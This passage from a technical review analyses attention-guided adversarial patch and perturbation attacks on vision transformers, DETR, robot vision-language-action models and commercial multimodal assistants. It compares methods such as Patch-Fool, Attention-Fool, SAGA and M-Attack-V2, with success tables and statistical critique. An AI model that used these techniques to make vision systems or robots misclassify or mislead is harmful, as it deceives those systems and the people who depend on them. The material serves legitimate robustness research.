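With one patch, choosing the patch by attention lowers robust accuracy more than choosing it at random, by 1.20 points on DeiT-Ti, 1.16 on DeiT-S and 2.64 on DeiT-B. Some of this difference may be due to which images were sampled. A robust accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 0.5 points for DeiT-S and 0.9 for DeiT-B. If the two measurements were independent, the 95% margins on the three differences would be about 1.2, 1.4 and 2.3 points. The difference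 on DeiT-S is within its margin, and the other two only just exceed theirs. These margins are probably too wide, because both rules were tested on the same images, and comparing the results image by image would be more precise. All three differences also favor attention, so the advantage is most likely real but small.

Gradient saliency fails much more clearly on DeiT-S. It leaves the model 4.29 points more accurate than random choice does, with a margin of about 1.6. Under a small cap on the change to each pixel, the patch with the largest average gradient is the best choice according to the first-order formula. But Patch-Fool has no cap, and its changes are so large that the gradient at the clean image may be a poor guide to where they end up. On ResNet-50 the same rule works well and lowers robust accuracy by 7.57 points compared with random choice.

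The gap between choosing patches by attention and choosing them at random narrows as the attacker alters more patches, mainly because the attack already fools nearly every image. With two patches on DeiT-S, one selection rule leaves about nine images correctly classified and the other about five. The selection rule could matter more under a weaker attack. When Fu and colleagues capped the changes at 8/255, a one-patch attack left DeiT-S with a robust accuracy of 66.83%, but they compared the selection rules only without a cap.

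The layer that supplies the attention scores matters about as much as whether patches are chosen by attention or at random. On DeiT-B, robust accuracy was 21.27, 23.96, 23.00, 22.48, 21.03 and 21.67% with scores from layers 1 to 6, respectively. Layer 2 is less than a point better than random choice. Layer 5 gives 21.03% here but 22.12% in the main comparison, which suggests how much results vary between runs. Fu and colleagues found that early layers generally guide the attack better than later ones. They attribute this to each layer mixing information between tokens, so that by the later layers a token no longer represents the patch at its position.

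The most attended patch can also be one that contains little information, such as a piece of blank sky. Vision transformers tend to produce a few tokens with unusually large activations, called high-norm tokens, in such patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how these tokens draw excessive attention, and *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, treats this as a regular feature of the architecture. Adding spare tokens to the input, called registers, moves the excess attention onto them, so the ranking of patches also depends on whether the model has registers. High-norm tokens also affect attacks that measure attention in other ways. In *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), choosing the tokens whose alteration most disrupts self-attention favoured high-norm tokens, so the attack needed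 a penalty to spread its choices.

Even a perfect measure of what the model uses might be a poor guide to this kind of attack. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that DeiT withstands natural corruption of a patch better than a ResNet, but is significantly more vulnerable to adversarial patches. So what an attacker puts in a patch can do much more harm than the loss of its original contents. Attention on the clean image ranks patches by those original contents, which Patch-Fool overwrites. Attention also shifts during an attack, so *PA-Attack* (2026), which uses attention to decide which tokens of an image encoder to disturb most, adjusts the weights it gives them in a second stage.

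### Making a patch attract attention

An attacker can also optimise the patch so that other tokens attend to it, wherever it is. This is a separate use of attention from choosing the location, and Patch-Fool does both. Its full objective adds to the classification loss $J_{CE}$ the attention that the chosen patch $p$ receives in every layer:

$$J = J_{CE} + \alpha \sum_l \sum_{h,i} a_p^{(l,h,i)}$$

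with $\alpha = 0.002$. The two parts can pull the pixels in opposite directions. When they do, Patch-Fool removes from the attention gradient the component that works against the classification loss.

On DeiT-B, with one patch, this lowered robust accuracy from 22.12% to 18.95%, a slightly larger improvement in the attack than choosing the patch by attention gave. When Fu and colleagues summed the two losses without the correction, the attention term made the attack much weaker, and robust accuracy rose to 63.46%. They attribute this to poor convergence.

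In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) argue that Patch-Fool optimises the wrong quantity. A softmax produces the attention weights, so a token's weight $a$ changes with its match score at a rate of $a(1-a)$. The rate is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5, but only about 0.001 at a weight of 0.001. To lift a token's weight from 0.001 to 0.5, an attacker must raise its score by 6.9, and the gradient at the start barely indicates that doing so would help. The softmax is said to be saturated in this flat region.

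Saturation also affects attacks that use only the classification loss. Let $X$ hold the tokens that enter an attention head, $A(X)$ the attention weights and $W_V$ the matrix that produces the values. By the product rule, the gradient of the head's output has two parts:

$$\nabla_X\big(A(X)\,X\,W_V\big) = \big[(\nabla_X A(X))\,X + A(X)\,1_X\big]\,W_V$$

Here $1_X$ is a matrix of ones. The first part is the effect of changing the attention weights, and the second is the effect of changing the values while the weights stay fixed. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the ratio of the first part to the second on 100 images for each of six ViT and DeiT models. In the first eight layers the median ratio was between 0.03 and 0.08, so the attention part was typically about 20 times smaller. PGD follows the sign of the total gradient, so the attention weights have little influence on its steps. The imbalance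 was smaller in the last layer, where the ratio ranged from 0.10 to 0.47.

Their attack, Attention-Fool, works on the query-key products before the softmax, where the gradient doesn't fade. If $i^*$ is the token under the adversarial patch, the loss for one head in one layer is the average match between all $n$ queries and that token's key:

$$\mathcal{L}_{kq}^{hl} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \frac{q_j \cdot k_{i^*}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

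The attack raises this loss together with the classification loss. It combines heads and layers with a smooth version of the maximum, so the optimiser can concentrate on the heads that are easiest to fool. A second version counts only the query of the class token, an extra token that gathers the information used for classification.

A single key can attract every query because, in trained models, the queries often lie close together and far from the keys. Moving one key towards the queries then brings it closer to all of them. If queries and keys were intermingled, moving a key towards some queries would take it away from others.

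The two attacks differ in where they put the patch and how they optimise it, so Lovisotto and colleagues kept both the same. They placed a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner of each of 1,000 ImageNet images, and optimised it with each loss for 250 steps of PGD with momentum. These are the robust accuracies, in per cent. "384" marks models with larger inputs, in which the patch covers 0.17% of the image instead of 0.5%.

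| Loss | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-T | DeiT-B | DeiT-B-384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0 | 86.4 | 69.4 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Classification loss only | 3.1 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 16.8 | 41.7 |
| Patch-Fool loss | 17.5 | 47.8 | 3.2 | 52.9 | 68.2 |
| Attention-Fool, all queries | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 39.8 |
| Attention-Fool, class token | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 40.6 |

The class-token version beats the plain classification loss on all five models. The gain is large on ViT-B-384, modest on DeiT-B and within sampling error on DeiT-B-384. On some models, a better optimiser strengthens the attack at least as much as the attention term does. Adding momentum to PGD, with no attention term, had already lowered the robust accuracy of DeiT-B from 36.0% to 16.8%.

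Patch-Fool's loss does worse than the plain classification loss on every model, although it helped in Fu and colleagues' own test. This may be because of saturation, or because the loss depends on a careful balance between its two parts, which a change of optimiser could upset. The pattern resembles the 63.46% that Fu and colleagues got by summing the losses. Attention-Fool is also fragile. It rescales queries and keys so that heads and layers are comparable, and without this step the all-queries version left ViT-B with a robust accuracy of 81.6%, close to its accuracy without an attack. So the comparison supports computing the loss before the softmax, but it doesn't prove that saturation caused Patch-Fool's weaker results.

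The patch's location matters much less for the vision transformers than for the convolutional network. A patch in the corner of a photograph, which rarely contains the main object, reduces ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% to 0.1%. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved the patch to the centre, the class-token version of the attack left accuracy at 0.2% on ViT-B, 11.7% on DeiT-B and 45.9% on DeiT-B-384, none far from the corner results. For ResNet-50, attacked with the classification loss, accuracy was 49.0% with the patch in the corner and 31.1% with it in the centre. This agrees with Fu and colleagues, who found that guided selection helped more on ResNets.

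Misdirecting attention can be enough to make an object detector fail. DETR finds objects by passing the output of a convolutional network through a transformer. On 100 images, one version of DETR had a mean average precision (a standard detection score out of 100) of 54.4. A small patch near the top left corner reduced the score to 31.8 when trained with the usual loss, and to 2.1 when trained with a loss that only drew attention to the patch in the first transformer layer. The scoring ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the patch was making the model miss objects elsewhere. With a smaller convolutional network and a slightly smaller patch, the attention loss alone did no better than the usual one (38.1 against 37.7). An effective patch also doesn't have to dominate a heat map. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, found the Grad-CAM peak outside the patch in 53.70% of cases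 on ResNet-50 and 81.30% on Swin-B, a vision transformer.

### Patch location since 2022

Newer studies test patch location more often, but few use a transformer's own attention. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) place a patch at the peak of a Grad-CAM map, which they compute on a ResNet-50 for the class they want the attacked model to output. They compare this with random and central placement. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent.

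| Model | Patch side (pixels) | Random | Centre | Grad-CAM peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 32 | 2.66 | 96.74 | 98.38 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64 | 87.91 | 79.89 | 99.99 |
| ViT-B/32 | 32 | 22.26 | 98.01 | 33.39 |
| ViT-B/32 | 64 | 27.64 | 83.91 | 99.93 |
| ViT-L/16 | 32 | 22.26 | 65.88 | 95.35 |

Placing the patch at the Grad-CAM peak usually works best, sometimes by a huge margin, but the results are too erratic to attribute the advantage to location. On ViT-B/32, the small patch does 65 points better at the centre than at the Grad-CAM peak, while the large patch does 16 points worse there than at the peak. On ViT-B/16, quadrupling the area of a central patch makes the attack less successful. A neural network generates the patches, and differences in how well its training went could cause these swings. The random-placement results for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 with the small patch are identical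 to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, avoid the problem by keeping the patch fixed. They pasted ready-made adversarial patches at every second pixel position across 50,000 images and recorded what a ResNet-50 predicted each time. One patch, 50 pixels on a side, fooled the network from at least one position in 84% of the images it had classified correctly. The same patch succeeded on 39% at a random position, and on 46% at the position where it covered the most of the object, according to a separate segmentation model. Covering the object therefore gave about a sixth of the improvement over random placement that the best position gave. For a second patch the three rates were 94%, 32% and 36%, which makes the share about a fifteenth. The best position is a demanding standard because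 it is chosen from thousands of tries, but the experiment shows that a patch on the object can be much less effective than one at the weakest point.

This benchmark's first release covers only ResNet-50, so it has no equivalent map for transformers yet. *Vision Transformers* (2025) studies realistic patches on transformer classifiers but leaves the effect of placement to future work.

The closest recent test of a transformer's own attention is *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which attacks OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The attack places a patch on the three-by-three window of tokens that receives the most attention from the instruction's words. On ten simulated tasks, this made the robot fail more often than random placement did, with everything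 else held fixed. But the words of an instruction such as "open the middle drawer" are likely to attend to the drawer, and a patch there hides it from the robot. A plain grey square in the same place would show how much of the effect comes from hiding the object. The paper leaves comparisons with stronger placement rules to future work.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, attack the same model with small changes of at most 4/255 to fewer than 10% of the patches, choosing those that receive the most attention in the image encoder. The robot failed in 91.4% of attempts, compared with 90.7% when they perturbed the whole image and 23.5% with no attack. Most of the whole-image perturbation was evidently unnecessary, but without a test on randomly chosen patches, the result can't show that the most-attended patches were the right ones to attack.

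The other variant perturbs the whole image and multiplies the gradient by the attention map. With a tighter cap of 2/255 on the perturbation, it raised the failure rate from 39.2% to 47.4%. This gain is hard to explain because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, and multiplying by a positive weight doesn't change the sign. As written, the weighted and unweighted attacks should be almost identical, so the gain probably comes from an implementation detail missing from the formulas.

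Other recent attacks test locations directly instead of using an attention map. *InfraQR* (2026), an attack on vision-language models that read infrared images, tests 16 positions along the image's edges before optimising the patch, using only the model's outputs. It then gives the competing attacks the same position, so that differences in success reflect the patches. *InfraPatch* (2026) draws five random positions, optimises a patch for ten steps at each, and continues from the most promising one for up to 290 more. The search adds at most 40 steps out of 340, and it measures how much damage a patch does at each position, which an attention map can only estimate.

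## Does aiming at attended regions help against vision-language models?

Following an attention map probably helps an attacker a little against vision-language models. The main evidence is the Stage-wise Attention-Guided Attack (SAGA), which Kwak and colleagues tested on fourteen models and which had a higher success rate than earlier attacks on all of them. But when they ran the same attack on regions with low attention scores, its success rate fell by only about 3 percentage points on one model and 4 on another.

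These attacks are targeted and rely on transfer. The attacker picks a caption, such as one about two giraffes beside a beige building, and perturbs an unrelated photograph so that the target model describes it that way.

### Attacks that perturb random crops

SAGA builds on M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. M-Attack's surrogates are three CLIP models, which turn images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. An image and a caption that match get similar embeddings. At each step, M-Attack takes a random crop covering at least half of the photograph, enlarges it to full size, and changes its pixels to bring its embedding closer to that of a target image.

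M-Attack uses no attention map, but its perturbation still builds up in the centre of a photograph because random crops include the centre more often than the edges.

Cropping was essential for transfer. When Li and colleagues matched the whole photograph to the whole target image, the surrogate models' embeddings of the two became more similar than with any other method they compared, yet the attack transferred worst. Matching crops made the embeddings less similar, but the attack transferred much better.

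*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) extended M-Attack to match local details as well. Its method, FOA-Attack, groups each image's patch embeddings into a few clusters and rewards a close match between the two sets. It also gives more weight to surrogate models on which the attack is progressing slowly. On 100 images, FOA-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o 81% of the time, compared with 76% without the local matching and 73% for M-Attack.

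### How SAGA orders the regions

SAGA takes random crops from a planned sequence of regions rather than from the whole photograph. It ranks the patches by the cross-modal attention map described earlier, then selects regions in ten stages. The first stage draws on the 10% of patches with the most attention, the second on the top 20%, and so on until the last draws on the whole image. Each stage adds up to three regions with high average attention, preferably with little overlap. The attack works through the regions in order, changing only the pixels inside the current one.

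The perturbation therefore starts in the attended area and spreads beyond it. The per-pixel cap of 16/255 applies to the whole image throughout the attack, and the attention map determines which pixels are changed earlier and more often.

SAGA also differs from the earlier attacks in ways unrelated to attention. Its crops cover 50 to 90% of a region that may itself be small, so they are often much smaller than M-Attack's. SAGA also moves the crop's embedding towards that of a target caption, whereas M-Attack and FOA-Attack, as published, use a target image. Kwak and colleagues measure success by comparing captions, which could favour an attack that optimises for a caption. But using a caption could also put SAGA at a disadvantage, since Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which matching images transferred better than matching text.

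### Results on fourteen models

Kwak and colleagues ran each attack on 1,000 photographs, with the same surrogates, cap and number of steps. The language model gpt-oss-20b scored the captions, with 0.5 as the threshold for success. These are the success rates in per cent.

| Target model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 35 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 25 | 35 |
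| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 35 | 43 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 44 | 45 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35 | 36 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62 | 65 | 67 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 17 | 18 | 25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 42 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 40 | 43 | 56 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52 | 53 | 57 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 57 | 62 | 63 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 42 | 42 | 47 |

SAGA's lead over the better of the two earlier attacks ranges from 1 to 14 points, with a median of 5. For success rates near 50% on 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error on a difference is about 4.4 points if the two measurements are independent. The lead is within its margin of error on four models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, Llama 4 Maverick and the two Qwen3-VL models). But SAGA leads on all fourteen models, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

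The lead over FOA-Attack is less secure than it looks in the table, because FOA-Attack did much worse here than in its original tests. Jia and colleagues reported 77.3% on GPT-4.1, 79.6% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 38.1% on Gemma 3-4B, compared with 62, 65 and 18% in Kwak and colleagues' reimplementation. M-Attack's results on the same models differ by only 4 to 6 points between the two papers, so stricter scoring doesn't fully explain FOA-Attack's drop unless it penalises that attack in particular.

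One possible cause is that Jia and colleagues repeated failed attacks with more clusters, which raised success on GPT-4o from 76% to 81% in a test on 100 images. If FOA-Attack had kept its original lead over M-Attack on those three models, it would have beaten SAGA on all of them.

SAGA also changes the image less. The mean and root-mean-square changes in the next table are for pixel values from 0 to 1. LPIPS estimates how different two images look by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them, and BRISQUE scores how unnatural the attacked image looks without comparing it to the original. Lower is better except for SSIM and PSNR, which measure similarity to the original.

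| Measure | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change | 0.0317 | 0.0321 | 0.0269 |
| Root-mean-square change | 0.0372 | 0.0376 | 0.0330 |
| SSIM | 0.742 | 0.739 | 0.782 |
| PSNR (decibels) | 28.59 | 28.51 | 29.65 |
| LPIPS | 0.228 | 0.229 | 0.197 |
| BRISQUE | 26.84 | 26.71 | 22.51 |

The cap is 0.063 on the same scale, so SAGA uses about 43% of the allowed change, and the other two use about 51%. This is an advantage, since stronger attacks often cause more distortion. The lower distortion may come from the schedule rather than the map, because any schedule that starts changing some pixels only near the end gives them less time to reach the cap. Comparing SAGA's distortion with that of a schedule of random regions would separate the two effects.

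### Does attention predict sensitivity?

The case for using the attention map rests on a correlation between attention and adversarial sensitivity. Kwak and colleagues paired 10 photographs with each of 5 target captions and drew 20 random crops for each pair, 1,000 in all. For each crop, they took one gradient step confined to that crop and recorded how much the attack's loss changed. They compared this change with average attention inside the crop, for every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B and two LLaVA models. In most layers, crops with more attention produced larger changes in the loss.

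The 1,000 measurements come from only ten photographs, so they are much less informative than 1,000 independent measurements would be. The attention map depends on the photograph and not on the target caption, so each layer has only ten maps. In a typical photograph, the main object is near the centre, attracts attention and affects the embedding, so a map that only marked the centre might show a similar correlation. A test that treats the crops as independent will overstate how well the result generalises.

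Kwak and colleagues also used this experiment to choose the layer that supplies the map. The correlation peaked at layer 29 in Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 17 in LLaVA-7B and layer 6 in LLaVA-13B. These peaks don't fall at a consistent depth, and the highest of many noisy correlations is likely to be an overestimate. Repeating the measurement at the chosen layer on new photographs would show how much of the correlation remains.

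Running the whole attack with maps from other layers provides a partial check. On Qwen3-VL-235B, success was 63% with layers 29 and 17, whose maps correlate well with sensitivity, and 58% with layer 4, whose map correlates less well. On GPT-5 mini, success was 41% with layer 29, 40% with layer 17 and 36% with layer 4. If each figure comes from 1,000 images, the 5-point gaps between layers 29 and 4 just exceed their margins of error. With layer 4, SAGA does no better than FOA-Attack, which scored 62% on Qwen3-VL-235B and 36% on GPT-5 mini, so a poor map removes SAGA's lead on at least these two models.

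The choice of model for the map matters less. Maps from LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-13B and Qwen3-VL-8B gave success rates of 69, 71 and 67% against LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 61, 63 and 63% against Qwen3-VL-235B. A map from the target's own family therefore has no consistent advantage. The maps may be useful because they capture something most models share, such as the location of the main object.

### Where attention goes when the attacker suppresses it

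Kwak and colleagues base the order of the regions on how softmax redistributes attention. Write the softmax weight of patch $i$ as $a_i = e^{z_i}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum in the denominator. The attacker perturbs a hotspot, a group of highly attended patches, whose total weight falls from $m$ to $m'$. Suppose that the scores of all other patches stay the same. Then only the denominator changes for a patch $j$ outside the hotspot:

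$$a_j' = \frac{e^{z_j}}{Z'} = a_j\,\frac{Z}{Z'}$$

Every patch outside the hotspot is multiplied by the same factor. The weights outside add up to $1-m$ before the attack and $1-m'$ after it, so the factor must be $(1-m')/(1-m)$. The gain of each patch is therefore

$$a_j' - a_j = a_j\,\frac{m-m'}{1-m}$$

In the earlier toy image, the weight on the cat's face fell from 0.61 to 0.17. The factor is therefore 2.1, so the weight on the body more than doubled.

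The rule predicts that patches with more attention before the attack gain more attention from it. Kwak and colleagues checked this on 1,000 images by attacking the top 10% of patches and measuring attention before and after. The map has 576 patches, so the hotspot has about 58. Their average weight was 0.00684 before the attack, for a total of about 0.39, and the attack roughly halved that total. This gives $(m-m')/(1-m) \approx 0.32$, so each patch outside the hotspot should gain about 32%. The table compares this prediction with the measured averages per patch, in thousandths.

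| Region | Before | After | Predicted gain | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspot (top 10%) | 6.84 | 3.45 | – | −3.40 |
| Next-salient (next 10%) | 1.74 | 2.49 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Remaining 80% | 1.11 | 1.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The rule correctly predicts that both groups of patches gain, but it predicts a 32% gain for each, whereas the next-salient patches gained 43% and the remaining patches 27%. Redistribution alone can't produce this difference, so the attack must also have changed scores outside the hotspot, raising those of the next-salient patches relative to the rest. Kwak and colleagues measured such changes and describe the rule as an approximation.

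Their control experiment supports the same conclusion. Perturbing a random region outside the hotspot also lowered the hotspot's attention. If a perturbation changed scores only where it was applied, the hotspot would have lost attention only when the perturbed region gained some, and in proportion to the hotspot's earlier weight. But in the random attacks, a region's attention before the attack did not correlate with the later change in its attention. For attacks on the hotspot the correlation was 0.41, so earlier attention accounts for about 17% of the variation in the changes.

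Converting the table's averages to totals gives a different result. The next-salient region has only about 58 patches and gained 0.04 of the total attention, while the remaining 461 patches gained 0.14. About three quarters of the attention that moved therefore went to the region the map ranks lowest.

Even an exact rule for how attention is redistributed would not help an attacker choose the next region. The attack needs regions where a perturbation has a large effect, and the rule predicts only where attention goes. The rule also leaves the ranking of the untouched patches unchanged, so an attacker who follows it would choose the same next region as one who ignores redistribution.

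### How much does the choice of region matter?

To isolate the effect of region choice, Kwak and colleagues kept the staged schedule but replaced the high-attention regions with random or low-attention ones. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Regions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| High attention (SAGA) | 49 | 47 |
| Random | 47.2 | 45 |
| Low attention | 46.2 | 43 |
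| Better of M-Attack and FOA-Attack | 36 | 42 |

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, SAGA leads the better of the earlier attacks by 13 points, and it keeps more than 10 of those points when it starts from the regions with the least attention. On Qwen3.8 27B, its lead is 5 points, which falls to 3 with random regions and 1 with low-attention regions. Attention could account for most of the lead on Qwen, but the lead and the differences between starting regions are both small.

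The differences between types of region are all within their sampling margins. Kwak and colleagues give no sample size for this test, but the decimals in the Gemini results are impossible with 100 images and possible with either 500 or 1,000. Again treating the measurements as independent, the 95% margin on a difference is about 4.4 points with 1,000 images and about 6.2 with 500, while the largest difference in the test is 4 points. The types of region rank in the same order on both models. If region made no difference and the two results were independent, both models would produce that particular order only once in 36 times. The results may well not be independent, because the same attacked images could have gone to both models.

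The test may also understate how much an attention map helps. If the low-attention schedule mirrors SAGA's, it begins with the bottom 10% of patches and ends with the whole image. It draws on patches in the top half of the map from the sixth stage on, and can reach the most attended patches in the last stage. Each stage has 30 steps, and a pixel moving one grey level per step needs only 16 to reach the cap, so the schedule can still perturb the most attended patches heavily before it finishes. A better test would confine each version of the attack to its own region throughout, with regions of equal size.

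Attention may matter more for other target models, as the results with layer 4 suggest. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack's other settings matter at least as much as attention. Success fell from 49% to 43% with five stages instead of ten, and to 42% with one region per stage instead of three. Both changes make the crops less varied, and using five stages also makes the early regions larger. The default of ten stages and three regions had the best average on four models that are also in the main comparison, so that comparison may slightly favour SAGA.

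### Order and repeated maps

On some models, the order of the regions has a larger effect than their location. Kwak and colleagues changed only the order, keeping the same list of high-attention regions and the same number of updates. The reversed schedule starts with the last regions, the random one shuffles the list, and the cyclic one moves to the next region after every step and repeats the list until the steps run out. The table gives success rates in per cent, with FOA-Attack's results from the main comparison for reference.

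| Schedule | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-VL-235B | GPT-5 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 49 | 32 | 46 | 33 | 40 |
| Random | 47 | 35 | 48 | 32 | 41 |
| Cyclic | 49 | 37 | 51 | 36 | 43 |
| SAGA's order | 49 | 44 | 63 | 41 | 49 |
| FOA-Attack | 35 | 42 | 62 | 36 | 44 |

SAGA's average lead over FOA-Attack disappears if the list is in any other order. On Qwen3-VL-235B, reversing the list lowers SAGA's score by 17 points, far more than sampling error could explain with 1,000 images.

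This doesn't show that attention rank is the right guide to order, because the regions also grow from stage to stage. Reversing the list puts large regions first as well as less attended patches. Size may be the more important factor. A pixel can reach the cap within a single stage, so late updates can overwrite early ones. SAGA's order ends with large regions, which resemble the whole photograph the target model receives, while the reversed order ends with close-ups. Shuffling the attention map while keeping the small-to-large order would separate the two explanations on the three models where order matters.

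On Gemini 2.5 Flash, order and region type make little difference. Every order gives 47 to 49%, and every type of region gives 46 to 49%. SAGA's large lead on that model must therefore come from something all these versions share. The obvious candidates are the small, varied crops and the use of a caption as the target.

Recomputing the map during the attack barely raises the success rate. Kwak and colleagues tested a version that draws a new map at each stage, using the partly perturbed image and a new caption. Across nine models, average success was 48%, compared with 47% for the single fixed map. The new maps helped on four models, hurt on three and made no difference on two. They also quadrupled the time per image, from 81 to 324 seconds. One possible explanation is that, under the redistribution rule, the ranking of untouched patches stays the same. But the result would be similar if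 the exact content of the map had little effect on the attack.

### Other judges and thresholds

The measured success rate of these attacks depends heavily on which model scores them. Kwak and colleagues had two other language models score the captions from five target models, with the same threshold of 0.5. These are the average success rates in per cent.

| Judge | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA |
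|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.6 | 44.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31.9 | 33.3 | 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.1 | 26.6 | 32.1 |

Changing the judge can lower SAGA's success rate by 19 points, but SAGA stays 5 to 7 points ahead of FOA-Attack and ranks first on all five models under every judge.

The threshold has a similar effect. On four models, SAGA's average success rate was 68% when a score above 0.3 counted as success, 48% at 0.5, 36% at 0.7 and 20% at 0.8. FOA-Attack's average was 6 to 9 points lower at each threshold. Under the judge's instructions, scores from 0.3 to 0.5 mean that two captions share a general theme but differ in what they describe. Li and colleagues reported that M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 95% of 100 images, but they used the 0.3 threshold, so that figure isn't comparable with those in the main table.

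Counting keywords instead of asking for a similarity score gives mostly the same ranking. SAGA's captions contained more of the target's keywords on three of four models. On Llama 4 Maverick, FOA-Attack did slightly better, with all the keywords present in 22% of cases, compared with 19% for SAGA.

The attacks also disrupt answers to questions about an image, though here SAGA's lead is slight. On 100 questions, the average accuracy of four models fell from 71.3% on clean images to 44.3% with SAGA, 46.9% with M-Attack and 47.3% with FOA-Attack. With 100 questions, differences of up to 3 points between attacks are well within sampling error.

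These checks show that SAGA's lead doesn't depend on one judge. But none of them repeats the comparison between high-attention, random and low-attention regions, so they don't show that the part of the lead due to attention is equally stable.

### Gains without a map

Other changes to M-Attack have produced larger gains without using attention to choose regions. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that M-Attack's steps often work against each other. Even when two crops of the same photograph overlapped by 60%, their gradients were almost unrelated. Shifting the crop even slightly changes the contents of every patch in a vision transformer's input.

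M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops at each step, so that the parts specific to one crop tend to cancel. It also adds two images similar to the target, carries over information from earlier steps, and uses a different set of CLIP models. On 100 image pairs, the success rate rose from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The mean change to the image also rose, from 0.030 to 0.038, whereas SAGA lowered it.

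An ablation on GPT-6 Luna suggests that averaging matters a good deal. The full attack succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 44% when it used a single crop per step and 32% with neither averaging nor added images. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on a difference is about 14 points, so the effect of averaging alone is uncertain. The full attack scored 68% on GPT-6 Astra in this ablation but 60% in the main comparison, which shows how much such results can vary.

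SAGA may gain from a similar effect, because it spends ten steps in a row on crops of the same region. The cyclic schedule removes these runs and does worse on three of the four models, as this explanation would predict. If the explanation is right, part of the benefit of SAGA's order comes from steadier gradients, and an attacker could get that part without an attention map.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that a variant of FOA-Attack succeeded on 82.1% of 1,000 pairs against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 70.5% for M-Attack-V2. Neither paper compares its attack with SAGA, and Kwak and colleagues don't include M-Attack-V2 in their comparisons, so it is unclear whether choosing regions by attention would still help an attack that already averages over many crops.

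## Can perturbing regions outside the attention map help an attack?

An attacker with no access to the target model has to compute the attention map on another model. The map is useful only if both models rely on the same parts of the image; otherwise, it may leave out regions that matter to the target. Some transfer attacks work better when they perturb those regions in addition to the attended ones, rather than instead of them.

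### Do different models use the same regions?

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) states the usual assumption that image classifiers learn similar features, so an attack on the features that stand out in one model should also work on others. Chen and colleagues base their attack on the same idea. But when Wang, He and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps of attacked images, the surrogate's maps differed from the target's. This is weak evidence that the models rely on different regions, because a perturbation that fools only the surrogate will change the surrogate's map and leave the target's mostly unchanged, even if both models used identical regions of the clean image.

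A better test uses clean images. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) computed relevance maps for 5,000 ImageNet images on one model and tested them on another. They started from a blurred version of each image, revealed pixels in the order given by the map, and tracked the second model's confidence in the class. The average confidence, rescaled so that the blurred image scores 0 and the original scores 1, measures how useful the first model's map is for the second. The models included the convolutional networks VGG19 and ResNet-50 and the transformers DeiT-S and Swin-T.

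| Map computed on | Tested on VGG19 | Tested on ResNet-50 | Tested on DeiT-S | Tested on Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.944 | 0.880 | 0.853 | 0.824 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.863 | 0.926 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| DeiT-S | 0.699 | 0.758 | 1.008 | 0.788 |
| Swin-T | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.848 | 0.943 |

Each model does best with its own map, so the models differ. But the maps from the convolutional networks work at least as well on each transformer as the other transformer's map does, while the transformers' maps work less well on the convolutional networks. Jiang and colleagues infer that older convolutional networks use fewer features, and that newer models use most of these plus others. A map that marked only the middle of the photograph might also score fairly well, so the high scores don't prove that the models agree on details.

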